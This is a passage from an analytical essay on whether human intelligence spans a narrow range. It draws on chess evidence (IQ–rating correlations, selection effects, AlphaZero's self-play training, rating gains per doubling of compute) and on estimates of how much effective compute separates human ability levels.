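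A narrow range of skill also lowers a correlation all by itself. If everyone in a sample is a strong club player, the differences between them are small and luck accounts for more of them. The ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 rating points, against the 200 that Elo assumed for players in general. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would have been with a wider spread:

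corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here u is the wider standard deviation divided by the narrower one. Increasing the standard deviation from 148 to 200 raises the ranked players' correlation from 0.14 to 0.19. Increasing it to 300, Grace's rough figure for chess players, raises the correlation to 0.28, close to the figure for unranked players. The formula can't settle the argument, because it assumes that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter at every level, which Ericsson denied. But a narrow spread could by itself account for most of the apparent weakening of the correlation among ranked players.

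The players in these studies were also bright, with an average IQ of 120.5 in the five studies that reported full IQ. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a 2017 review by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, puts chess players only half a standard deviation above non-players in overall cognitive ability, or about 107 on the IQ scale, so the people who agree to take an IQ test may be brighter than chess players generally. The tested players' scores were nearly as spread out as the general population's (a standard deviation of 14.8 against 15), so the usual objection that everyone in the sample is equally clever doesn't apply. But the samples lack people with scores of 80 or 90, so they can't show whether such people would do much worse at chess with the same practice.

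The group of 23 in England shows how much selection can distort a result. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007), in *Does chess need intelligence?*, tested 57 children at school chess clubs in Oxfordshire. In the whole group, IQ had a correlation of 0.55 with scores on a 55-item chess test. But among the 23 boys who played in competitions, those with lower IQs tended to have higher ratings. These boys had an average IQ of 133, against 114 for the other children, and had typically spent about 630 hours on chess, against about 80.

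Lower intelligence presumably doesn't make people better at chess. In this group the brighter boys had practised less, and once the researchers took practice into account, the negative effect shrank and was no longer significant. Selection can easily produce such a pattern. Suppose a team admits any child whose talent and practice, each scored out of ten, add up to at least ten. A child who scores 8 for talent needs only 2 for practice, while one who scores 3 needs 7. Even if talent and practice are unrelated among all children, the more talented children on the team will tend to have practised less. Grandmasters are selected much more strictly, so studying them alone would be a poor way to find out whether intelligence helps.

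### Intelligence and practice together

Bilalić and colleagues also examined how intelligence affects performance on the chess test in the whole group of 57. Sex and age explained 43% of the variance in scores. Adding IQ raised this to 57%, and then adding hours of practice raised it to 86%. Adding practice also lowered the coefficient for IQ from 0.41 to 0.16.

More than half of the apparent effect of intelligence overlapped with practice, because the brighter children had also practised more (a correlation of 0.44). Bilalić and colleagues think that intelligence might lead to practice, since a bright child may be more drawn to a game like chess, but that practising chess is unlikely to raise intelligence. If so, 0.41 is closer to the full effect of intelligence, and 0.16 is the effect among children who have practised for the same number of hours. If the brighter children practised more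 for some other reason, such as having keen parents, 0.16 would be the better estimate.

Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, studied the same question over whole careers. For every half-year from 1994 to 2016, they collected the ratings of Grabner's 90 Austrian players and the number of tournament games each had played. Intelligence and practice multiplied each other's effects. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age.

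This is the most direct evidence against Barnett's idea that people with equal backgrounds learn at equal rates, and it links differences in learning rate to intelligence, which the studies of practice hours could not do. It is also hard to reconcile with Ericsson's prediction, because if bright players get more out of every game, the gap between them and other players should grow with practice instead of fading. The two patterns can both occur if the less gifted players who fall behind stop entering tournaments, but nobody has shown that this happens.

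Intelligence alone had a small effect. According to Hess, in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*, practice alone explained 34% of the variance, intelligence alone 5%, and the two together, including their interaction, about 47%. The researchers acknowledge that they had no record of study outside tournaments or of the age at which players began.

Bruno Wiesend, a statistician, rejects the whole result. Wiesend (2022), in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, raises several objections of very different weight:

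- The players took the intelligence test once, in 2003 or 2004, and Vaci and colleagues used that score for all 22 years, although fluid reasoning declines from early adulthood. This probably matters less than he suggests, because people's raw scores change with age much more than their rank among people of the same age.
- Tournament games are a crude stand-in for practice. Vaci and colleagues partly concede this.
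- Grabner recruited through announcements at clubs and tournaments that offered players their own intelligence profile. Ericsson had suspected that strong players with high IQs were more likely to respond, which would inflate the correlation of 0.35. Wiesend extracted the scores from Grabner's published chart and found two clusters, around 98 and 126, where a normal sample would have one. Two clusters don't create a correlation by themselves, though they do suggest that the sample was unusual.
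- The statistical model treated about 20 observations of each player as if they came from different people.

The last objection is the serious one. A player who is 300 points stronger than average in one year will be about that much stronger in the next, so 20 ratings for one person provide far less evidence than 20 independent observations. The study had about 1,800 observations but only 90 intelligence scores, and a model that treats the observations as independent will make its estimates look far more precise than they are.

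Wiesend tried the same kind of model on 90 German players chosen at random. When he did not allow for individual differences, playing 60 games a year instead of 20 was associated with a clearly higher rating. When he gave each player an individual curve, the number of games made almost no difference in adulthood. He concludes that strong players play more because they are strong. The German records contain no IQ scores, so he could test only the part about practice. He also argues that his model fits 99% of the variation and theirs only 47%, but this is weak evidence because a model with a separate curve for every player will fit almost any data.

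Wiesend also complains that David Hambrick, who had published with one of the researchers, edited the paper for the journal. The journal rejected Wiesend's comment and decided the paper needed no changes, so his criticism appeared on a chess news site without peer review. The interaction between intelligence and practice is plausible, and most theories of intelligence predict it, but one self-selected group of 90 players is weak evidence for it.

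Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić found in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) that players were much better than non-players at planning and at cognitive reflection, which means checking a tempting first answer before giving it. The study doesn't settle the matter, because it had only 50 participants, didn't measure general intelligence, and can't show whether chess improved these abilities or people with these abilities took up chess.

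### What the correlations mean in rating points

Converting a correlation into rating points makes it easier to compare with the 2,082-point span. The conversion requires an estimate of how much chess players' ratings vary. Grace uses a rough standard deviation of 300 points, which she gets by dividing a 2,000-point range by seven.

With a correlation of 0.24, a difference of one standard deviation in ability (15 IQ points) predicts a difference of 0.24 × 300, or 72, rating points. People with IQs of 55 and 145 are six standard deviations apart, so their predicted gap is 432 points, about a fifth of the distance between a beginner and Carlsen. Grabner's correlation of 0.35 gives 105 points per standard deviation and 630 points in all, a little under a third of that distance.

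Jonathan Levitt, an English grandmaster, guessed at a stronger effect in his book *Genius in Chess*. Grace reports his figure of 300 points, calls it "unjustified", and uses it as the gain from about two standard deviations of intelligence. That makes 150 points per standard deviation, as if the correlation were 0.5. (If the 300 points were the gain from a single standard deviation, the correlation would have to be 1, and practice couldn't matter at all.)

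| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Points per standard deviation of ability | Points over six standard deviations | Share of the 2,082 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult samples in the meta-analysis | 0.11 | 33 | 198 | 10% |
| Average in the meta-analysis | 0.24 | 72 | 432 | 21% |
| Grabner's 90 players | 0.35 | 105 | 630 | 30% |
| Levitt's guess | 0.5 | 150 | 900 | 43% |

Even if Levitt's guess is right, something other than general ability accounts for more than half of the span. The estimates also shrink if players' ratings vary less than Grace supposes. With Elo's standard deviation of 200, the average correlation predicts only 288 points.

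The calculation also favours a high estimate of the role of intelligence because it compares people at opposite extremes of ability. We are interested in people at opposite extremes of chess rating, who may be much closer in ability. Carlsen and a beginner are 6.9 standard deviations apart in rating. With a correlation of 0.24, we should expect them to be only 1.7 standard deviations apart in ability, or about 25 IQ points, and an ability gap of that size predicts a difference of only 120 rating points. That is 6% of the span, the same as the share of variance in ratings that ability explains. The same data can therefore give an estimate of 21% for people chosen at the extremes of ability and 6% for people chosen at the extremes of rating.

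No such regression can show why ability and rating go together. The raw correlation of 0.24 combines any direct effect of intelligence on how well people play with any effect it has by making them practise more, as it may have done in Oxfordshire. It leaves out any effect of intelligence on who takes up chess and who gives it up. But some of the correlation may come from parents, schools or money, which can raise test scores and also pay for chess lessons.

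A further limit, which matters more for the narrow-range claim, is that IQ has no natural unit. Psychologists set the average at 100 and assign the other scores according to how rare they are, so an IQ of 145 means that about one person in 740 scores as high, not that the person is 45% more intelligent than average. A finding that six standard deviations of IQ are worth 432 rating points connects two scales that measure how people compare with one another. The 432 would be the same whether Yudkowsky's drawing is right or wrong about how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are.

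Grace used brain size to get closer to an absolute quantity. Its standard deviation is about 10% of the average brain. If each standard deviation multiplies brain size by 1.1, doubling a brain takes about seven of them. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, so doubling it should add about two standard deviations of intelligence. By Levitt's guess, that would add 300 rating points. The measured correlations of 0.24 and 0.35 between test scores and chess skill would reduce the gain to 144 or 210 points.

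Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points when their hardware doubles, so brains seem to gain at least twice as much from doubling in size, and perhaps ten times as much. Grace concludes that if AI comes to use methods closer to human thinking, it might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. This is one of the few arguments for a narrow building gap that uses human chess players, but it's fragile. Nobody has seen a healthy human brain twice the normal size, and a correlation among normal brains may not hold seven standard deviations out. Brain size and intelligence may also be correlated because good health improves both. Grace calls the correlations "problematic" but suggestive.

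### Damaged parts

Practice and intelligence together explained a little under half of the variance in Vaci's study. Grabner's longer list of causes explained slightly more than half. Some of the remaining variance comes from starting age, teaching, motivation and measurement error, but some probably comes from differences in aptitude that IQ tests don't pick up. The damaged-parts explanation, which Barnett adopted for people who can't learn calculus, is an argument against treating whatever practice doesn't explain as proof that human brains are far apart.

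The biological argument behind it comes from AI Impacts. Parents pass on new mutations in every generation, and most of those that have any effect do harm. Natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so every population carries some. Their number depends on how quickly mutations arise, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection works against that harm. If intelligence depends on many genes and evolution favoured it, people will always differ in how many harmful mutations they carry, and therefore in intelligence.

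A made-up example shows how large the differences could be. Suppose each harmful mutation removes 1% of remaining mental performance, and people carry 100 of them on average. By chance alone, the number varies with a standard deviation of about 10. Someone three standard deviations below the average carries 70 and performs at 49% of what an undamaged brain could do, while someone three above it carries 130 and performs at 27%. The first person performs 1.8 times as well, though both brains follow the same design. If each mutation removes 2% instead, the ratio rises to 3.4.

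The gap between the two people in this example would be the same whether building a brain better than the undamaged one took one small change or a million years of evolution. AI Impacts points out that damage to a machine doesn't show that it was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has much the same brain structure as a healthy one, but an engineer whose AI performed at the brain-dead person's level would still have nearly all the work to do.

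So Yudkowsky can't infer from the similarity of human brains that people perform alike, or that a machine that matches the weakest people is nearly as capable as the strongest. Nor can sceptics infer from the differences between people that intelligence is hard to improve, as Grace herself warned. AI Impacts suggests that other facts about human variation would be more informative. If people were getting smarter because of recent improvements in the brain's architecture, such improvements would probably be easy to find. If brains that used more energy were much smarter, adding hardware to machines would probably help a great deal.

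One participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion took the idea of damaged parts further. Because performance is much easier to ruin than to improve, the participant predicted that human performance would range from almost nothing up to some peak, with the median person well below the peak. Machines that improve gradually from nothing would then spend a long time inside the human range, as chess programs did. This is very different from the image of AI as a train that rushes through Humanville Station, because a machine would have to match an intact brain, not just a typical one, to pass the human range.

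The weak correlation between IQ and chess ratings is a problem for this explanation, though. A mutation that slows nerve signals or weakens connections throughout the brain should lower performance at nearly everything, including IQ tests. If such mutations caused most of the differences between chess players, IQ would predict ratings much better than it does. More specific mutations would fit the weak correlation, but chess is too recent for any gene to have evolved for it, and it's hard to see how a mutation could affect chess and little else. Mutations that impair the whole brain therefore probably account for no more of the span than general ability does.

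### Twofold differences and a 2,000-point span

Another argument for a narrow range uses abilities measured on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero. Examples are seconds, metres and the number of digits someone can repeat. On such a scale it makes sense to call one person twice as good as another, but on the IQ and Elo scales it doesn't. David Wechsler, who later created the best-known intelligence tests, collected measurements of this kind in a 1935 book. In the LessWrong discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen said he took from the book that, across capabilities as varied as possible, including running, the best person in a thousand is surprisingly often only two to three times as good as the worst.

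Gwern sees no obvious reason why the ratio should be two or three rather than ten or a hundred, and he takes the small ratio as a sign that all humans are "stamped out from the same mold". He suspects that normal distributions and harmful mutations explain it, but says he is still waiting for a quantitative argument. The made-up example above gives ratios of 1.8 and 3.4, but it can't be that argument, because changing how much harm a mutation does can produce nearly any ratio.

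The ratio of best to average doesn't grow much when we consider everyone alive instead of a thousand people. Suppose an ability follows a bell curve, and the best in a thousand is 2.5 times as good as the worst. The standard deviation is then about 14% of the average. The best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, or 1.9 times as good as an average person. If chess depended only on such an ability, Carlsen would have less than twice as much of it as the median human.

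Elo turns small, steady advantages into large odds, so a 2,082-point span, with odds of 160,000 to 1, can reflect a much smaller ratio of errors. By Regan's line, a beginner's error per move is about four times Carlsen's at his peak. That ratio isn't far outside Wechsler's range, although the beginner's figure lies well beyond Regan's data.

Knowledge explains more of the difference. Wechsler's ratios concern capacities that nearly everybody uses, such as running or remembering digits. A chess master has also learned many patterns, which psychologists have estimated at between 10,000 and 100,000, and Bilalić and colleagues mention computer simulations that put the number as high as 300,000. A beginner knows almost none, so the master knows thousands of times as many even if the two people memorise equally well. If people were like chess programs, speed alone couldn't produce the span. Three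 times the speed is about 1.6 doublings, which at 30 to 60 points per doubling adds less than 100 points.

Small differences can also multiply when a task needs several abilities at once. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. If a piece of research takes eight separate steps and one person is a third better than another at each, the eight advantages multiply to a factor of nearly ten. AI Impacts adds that it isn't clear how much of such gaps comes from general ability and how much from training or character.

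Both sides of the narrow-range dispute can use Wechsler's ratios. The ratios suggest that the basic abilities with which people learn chess vary by a factor of two or three, which supports the claim that the range of learning capacity is narrow. But an engineer who wants a machine to play chess or do physics has to match the results people achieve, and these can differ enormously even when the basic abilities don't. The ratios also come only from abilities that have a zero and a unit. General intelligence, the quantity along Yudkowsky's line, has neither, so a factor of two in digit span could correspond to a small or a very large difference in what a person can understand.

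## AlphaZero: from random play to champion strength in hours

Programmers wrote the chess knowledge of Hitech, Deep Blue and Rybka by hand, so every rating point those programs gained took human work. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself. It began by moving at random, and after four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, the winner of the previous year's computer championship. To people who hold the narrow-range claim, this looks like the quick crossing of the human range that the older programs never made. Their critics answer that older programs had already crossed the range, though they took forty years.

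### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero's engineers gave it the rules of chess and almost nothing else. It had no opening moves, no human games and no instruction that a queen is worth more than a rook. Traditional engines rely on thousands of rules that strong players helped to write (DeepMind, 2018).

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a program with two parts. One is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a board position into two outputs. The first output, *p*, is a probability for each possible move. The second, *v*, is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The other part is a search that explores possible continuations and applies the network to the positions it reaches. Training goes like this:

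1. The engineers set all the network's numbers at random, so its first moves and forecasts are worthless.
2. To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. It ends at a new position, where the network forecasts the result.
3. The program counts how often the simulations tried each first move. These counts, turned into probabilities, are called *π*. It picks its move at random according to *π*, with some added noise so that unlikely moves get a chance.
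4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. A training program adjusts the network so that *v* moves closer to *z* and *p* moves closer to *π*.
6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The adjustment in the fifth step reduces this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network forecasts the wrong result, and the second is large when its move probabilities disagree with the search. The third penalizes large values of the network's weights, θ.

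The method works because the search looks ahead, so its choice of move is usually better than the network's initial prediction. Once the network has learned to predict what the search would choose, the next search starts from better predictions and improves again. Suppose that in random games the side that keeps its queen wins a little more often. The network learns to rate such positions higher, the search chooses moves that keep the queen more often, and soon both sides protect their queens.

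"The rules alone" is a slight exaggeration. Silver and colleagues list a few other things they gave the program, such as a network whose layout matches the grid of the board and a cut-off that turns very long games into draws. They also reused search settings that DeepMind had tuned for Go. None of this tells a program how to play chess well.

### The training run

DeepMind first published the work as a preprint. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*) reported a longer match on hardware closer to that of the computer championship. The chips in the table are TPUs, which Google designs for neural networks.

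| | 2017 preprint | 2018 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Training time for chess | 9 hours | about 9 hours |
| Training steps, each with 4,096 positions | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Chips that played the games | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips that trained the network | 64 | 16 |
| Overtook Stockfish | 4 hours, 300,000 steps | 4 hours, 300,000 steps |
| Match against Stockfish | 100 games, 1 minute a move | 1,000 games, 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
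| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Rating lead that the score implies | about 100 points | about 50 points |

According to the preprint, AlphaZero played 44 million training games, with about 40 milliseconds of thinking time per move. In the journal version, Silver and colleagues add that repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the result wasn't luck.

Neither version gives the time at which AlphaZero passed the human champion. It must have done so within the first four hours, because by then it had passed Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person. A blog post by the chip-design software company Cadence gives Carlsen's rating at the time as 2835, while Stockfish 8, the version in the match, had a rating of about 3400 under tournament conditions.

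A more exact time would have to come from the rating curve, which is poorly suited to giving one. Silver and colleagues built the curve from games that saved versions of AlphaZero played against one another and against Stockfish at one second a move, with Stockfish fixed at its public rating. No human took part, so the point where the curve passes 2835 is only an estimate of when the program could have beaten Carlsen. Ratings from games between versions of the same program also tend to exaggerate the gaps between them. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests but only 379 on a list that includes many other engines.

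In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether a simple formula could recover familiar chess ideas, such as a passed pawn or king safety, from the activity inside networks saved at different stages of training. The network learned the values of the pieces between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000. King safety and mobility mattered to its forecasts only later. The ideas developed in much the same way in a second training run.

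At the original pace of 75,000 steps an hour, AlphaZero would have learned what the pieces are worth 8 to 24 minutes into training and its openings within 48 minutes. Knowing what the pieces are worth is roughly what separates a beginner from a player who moves at random. AlphaZero therefore probably reached the bottom of the human range within the first half hour and may well have needed longer than that to reach the top, though we can't tell from the curve. McGrath and colleagues also caution that their tests show only a correlation between the network's activity and human ideas, so the network could represent king safety without using it as a person would.

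### What starts the clock

The person who started the 2023 LessWrong discussion left AlphaZero out of the evidence. They measured the time between the first program to reach the level of a weak human and the first to become superhuman. By 2017, weak chess programs had existed for decades and superhuman ones had long since appeared, so AlphaZero's four hours of training fell outside that period. The person allowed, though, that AlphaZero's leap from self-play might be a better guide to how quickly future AI will cross the human range.

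Go shows how much the starting point matters when measuring progress. Slate Star Codex says programs took twenty years to get from being weaker than children playing under heavy handicaps to the top, but only six months to get from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol.

The argument for counting AlphaZero starts from Barnett's view that AI progress is mainly a matter of what computers can learn. If so, a system that learns is the right comparison for a claim about learning, and it doesn't matter that an older program with hand-written rules once played equally badly. Getting from Mac Hack, rated 1440, to Deep Blue took thirty years of human work, while AlphaZero could get from its half-hour level to its four-hour level just by continuing to train.

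The *building gap* between beginner and champion was narrow for AlphaZero, because from the engineers' point of view the two are the same program with different amounts of training. If a laboratory builds a general system of this kind and it reaches the level of a weak human, AlphaZero's four hours of training are a better guide to what follows than the forty years of earlier computer chess, because the laboratory already has a method that can take the system the rest of the way.

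But the laboratory would need to know that its method doesn't stop halfway. AlphaZero was far from the first chess program that learned, and Silver and colleagues review the earlier ones:

| Program | Year of paper | How it learned | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess | 1995 | Predicting game results from 175 hand-written features | Won 13% of games against the engine GnuChess |
| KnightCap | 2000 | Games against a strong computer opponent | Human master |
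| Meep | 2009 | Self-play from random starting weights | Won 13 of 15 games against international masters |
| Giraffe | 2015 | Self-play | About international master |
| DeepChess | 2016 | A database of human expert games | Strong grandmaster |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Self-play from random starting weights | Above Stockfish |

KnightCap, Giraffe and DeepChess all finished training at a level that some humans also reach. Getting further took new research each time, and 22 years passed between the first program in the table and the last. This third way of measuring the time counts only programs that learn but includes the time people spent designing them, and it gives about half of Grace's 49 years. The measurement is rough, because NeuroChess's strength against people is unknown and all the programs before AlphaZero relied on the older style of search. Still, anyone who times only AlphaZero's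 training run has picked the one attempt that passed through the whole human range.

Even a successful training run need not look like Yudkowsky's drawing. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* reports that one AlphaGo Zero run took about 15 hours to go from random play to a rating of 2400, around the level of the thousandth-best human Go player. It was somewhat above the best human at about hour 40. So it may have taken longer to pass the top thousand players than to reach their level.

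AlphaZero's four-hour result was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning through games, calls AlphaZero's learning general but limited to three games, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. The network that learned shogi can't play Go well. A critic of the narrow-range claim can therefore argue that AlphaZero shows how fast a machine can learn one game, but a single system with general intelligence would have to learn everything people do.

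Yudkowsky's arrow and Bostrom's train both describe the front line of AI research, so historical time is a fairer test of what they wrote than training time. By that measure, chess counts against them. Their claim is stronger if the front line moves to systems that improve through training, but then they need an argument that such systems won't stall within the human range, as KnightCap and Giraffe did.

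### Fast in hours, slow in games

AlphaZero trained quickly largely because of its hardware. It played for four hours on 5,000 chips, and a single chip would have needed about 2.3 years to play the same games. AlphaGo Zero also played many games in parallel. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, calculates that AlphaGo Zero's three days of training contained about eight years of thinking time, which is roughly a thousand games going on at once.

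AlphaZero's four hours on 5,000 chips amount to 20,000 chip-hours. A human player can't train in parallel like this. The average Argentinian master needed 11,053 hours, and Carlsen may have reached 25,000 by the age of 23. These totals are similar to AlphaZero's only by coincidence, since nobody knows how to convert an hour on a chip into an hour of human study. The "four hours" figure depends on how many chips DeepMind chose to use as well as on how easy chess is to learn. With 50 chips, the same method would have taken more than two weeks.

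Comparing games played instead of training time removes the effect of how many chips were used. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett says AlphaGo played a hundred million games and Lee Sedol 50,000, a ratio of 2,000, but gives no source for either number. The first looks too high for AlphaGo's successors. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. After 165,000 of its 700,000 training steps in Go, or about 5 million of its 21 million games, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. Both figures are about 100 times Barnett's total for Lee.

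AlphaZero had played about 19 million games of chess when it overtook Stockfish. If a grandmaster plays as many games as Lee did, that is about 380 grandmaster lifetimes. The number needed to reach Carlsen's level must be lower, because AlphaZero passed him earlier, but it would still be about 95 lifetimes if AlphaZero needed a quarter of those games.

So the same run was extremely fast measured in hours but extremely slow measured in games. For *narrow learning capacity*, the number of games is more informative. AlphaZero needed perhaps hundreds of times as many games as a human champion. That gap is far larger than the eightfold difference in hours among the Argentinian masters, so Barnett's point about human learners still holds with the smaller figures.

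Readers of Barnett's post objected that the number of games a person has played is a poor measure of how much they have learned from. Professional Go players also solve thousands of set problems and review games with other players, and one reader thought the number of games hardly matters once a player has a feel for the game. Chess players study databases of tens of thousands of other people's games and start from opening theory that took centuries to develop. AlphaZero had none of this to learn from, and Silver and colleagues report that it discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings during self-play. A fair count would credit the grandmaster with some share of everyone else's games, which would shrink the ratio of AlphaZero's games to the grandmaster's by an amount nobody can estimate.

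AlphaZero's games are also much shallower than a grandmaster's. At 40 milliseconds a move, a game of 40 moves a side lasts about three seconds. About 4,000 such games take as long as one serious tournament game, so AlphaZero could learn far more in a day than a grandmaster even if it learned a few hundred times less from each game.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

The number of hours and games AlphaZero needed depends on how the engineers set up its training. Computing power is another way to measure the human range, and engine programmers have used it since the 1970s. They run one copy of a program faster than another, have the two play each other, and convert the score into a difference in rating points.

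Ken Thompson ran the first well-known experiments of this kind in the late 1970s with his machine Belle. He varied how many moves ahead Belle searched, counting each side's move separately, and had each version play 20 games against the one that searched one move further. The three-move version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-move version, a gap of about 240 rating points. The four-move version scored 5½ against the five-move version, a gap of about 170 rating points. In a second experiment, he had versions that searched four to nine moves ahead play one another, with 20 games for each pair.

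Searching one move deeper took about 5.5 times as much work, or nearly two and a half doublings of speed. A gain of 250 points per extra move is therefore about 100 points per doubling, the figure that Thompson and the computer-chess writer Monty Newborn both used. Thompson found that the gains began to shrink above a rating of 2000. In 2005 he recalled calculating that a program searching 12 or 13 moves ahead would compete for the world title. Belle searched 8 moves ahead, and he put its rating at about 2300, so he must have assumed that further moves would add much less than 250 points each on average.

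Modern reruns confirm that the rating gains from extra computing power shrink as programs get stronger. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports an experiment that started Stockfish 8 at a rating of 3302 and 17.5 million positions per move, then halved its computing power twelve times. Each version played between 100 and 1,000 games against the next. The first six halvings lowered the rating by 272 points in total, with the first accounting for 14 and the fifth for 108. The last six lowered it by 1,127. After the final halving, Stockfish examined only about 4,300 positions per move and still had a rating of 1903, far above an ordinary club player.

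Over the lowest four steps, the rating falls from 2802 to 1903, which covers almost exactly the upper half of the human range. That is a loss of 899 points, or about 225 for each halving. The usual rule of thumb on chess forums is 70 points per doubling, and Grace gives 30 to 60. These figures can be reconciled because the value of a doubling isn't fixed. An engine that searches very few positions gains a great deal from searching twice as many, while one that already searches nearly everything relevant gains almost nothing. The point where the gains fall off also differs between engines. Houdini 3 dropped below 70 points per doubling at about 4 million positions a move, and Stockfish 8 at about 1 million.

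Converting 2,000 points, close to the whole distance from a beginner to Carlsen, shows how much depends on the figure one uses:

| Basis | Points per doubling | Doublings for 2,000 points | Increase in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, low figure | 30 | 67 | 100 billion billion times |
| Grace, high figure | 60 | 33 | 10 billion times |
| Forum rule of thumb | 70 | 29 | 400 million times |
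| Thompson and Newborn | 100 | 20 | 1 million times |
| Stockfish 8 between 1903 and 2802 | 225 | 9 | 500 times |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because the experimenter tested Stockfish against itself. If that exaggerates the rating gaps as much as it did between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, the true gain is nearer 135 points per doubling, and covering the human range takes a 30,000-fold increase. The row also assumes that the pattern continues below a rating of 1903, where nobody ran the experiment.

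The top row doesn't mean that Deep Blue needed 100 billion billion times the computing power of the 1957 program. By Moravec's estimate, the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew about ten-millionfold over those forty years, or some 23 doublings. At 30 to 60 points each, faster hardware would account for 700 to 1,400 of the 2,020 points, and better programming for the rest. The comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 gives a similar split. A typical good home computer became about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021, and the extra speed gained the old version 189 points, between 30% and 50% of the distance to the new one. The old version needed 32 times the computing power to draw level. (The experimenter ran only fast games, so longer ones might give a different split.)

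By the experimenter's estimate, Stockfish 8 slowed to the speed of a 1997 home computer would have played at about Kasparov's level. Programs running on home computers did not reach that level until around 2006, so about nine years of the slow crossing were spent finding better ways to use machines that people already owned. This is direct evidence against a *narrow building gap* in chess, because engineers had to do that work themselves.

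In 2017 AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's strength rose faster than Stockfish's as both programs got more thinking time, and in the 2018 matches it won even with a tenth of Stockfish's time. So how much a program gains from more computing power depends on its method, and a learned judgement of positions seems to increase that gain.

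Grace suspected the same of human brains, which by her rough estimate gain about 300 points from a doubling in size. The slowed-down Stockfish weakens the contrast she drew with chess programs, because the last three halvings of its computing power lowered its rating by 277, 201 and 335 points. A chess program that starts with very little computing power can therefore gain as much per doubling as she estimated for brains. Her figure for brains may reflect where people are on the curve rather than a better way of thinking.

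### How much computing power separates people

All those experiments change how much time a finished program has to choose its moves. For general ability, researchers have mostly looked at the computing power used in training, which is closer to what AlphaZero's four hours measure. They usually count *effective compute*, which treats a better algorithm as equivalent to the extra computing power the old algorithm would have needed to get the same result.

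Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability in a profession, with "huge error bars". He based this partly on exam results. OpenAI's GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and on several exams where the spread of human scores is known, it outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 (the SAT) to 1.9 (calculus) standard deviations.

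Redwood Research also gives two estimates that make the human range look narrower. The first, 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, comes from the correlation between brain size and IQ. The second, 2 to 4, comes from AlphaGo Zero, which went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best with less than three times the computing power. Greenblatt is cautious about the second estimate because comparing two points in one training run can make progress look too fast, and a bigger version of AlphaGo Zero apparently needed more computing power to reach the same ratings.

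A LessWrong post estimates a higher rate than 1.2 by comparing test scores. AI systems typically go from passing 10% of a test to passing 90% as their effective compute grows about tenfold. People go from a 10% to a 90% chance of answering an IQ question correctly over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations, and the range from IQ 55 to 145 corresponds to slightly less than two tenfold increases. The writer thinks a tenfold increase could be worth anywhere from 25 to 100 points.

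One weakness of this argument is that test designers choose how hard and how varied their questions are. One reader objected that they deliberately avoid questions AI would master too quickly, so the width of the AI curve may reflect the designers' choices more than AI's abilities. The writer also cites a project that gives AI systems unpublished IQ tests, where scores have risen by only 15 to 20 points a year while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. That is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points. The writer treats this rate as a lower bound because AI systems are strong on some questions and weak on others, which slows the rise in their overall scores. But overcoming that unevenness is part of building a general machine.

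For six standard deviations, roughly the distance between the least and most able of a thousand people, the estimates come out as follows:

| Basis | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Increase that spans six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's main estimate | 1.2 | 100,000 times |
| AlphaGo Zero's training curve | 2 to 4 | 30 to 1,000 times |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 10 to 1,000 times |
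| The LessWrong post | 3.3 | about 60 times |

These factors aren't very different from the ones for chess. If a standard deviation among chess players is 300 points, Greenblatt's main estimate corresponds to 360 points per tenfold increase, or 108 per doubling, close to the figure Thompson and Newborn used. The agreement is partly luck, since one figure is for training and the other is for thinking time.

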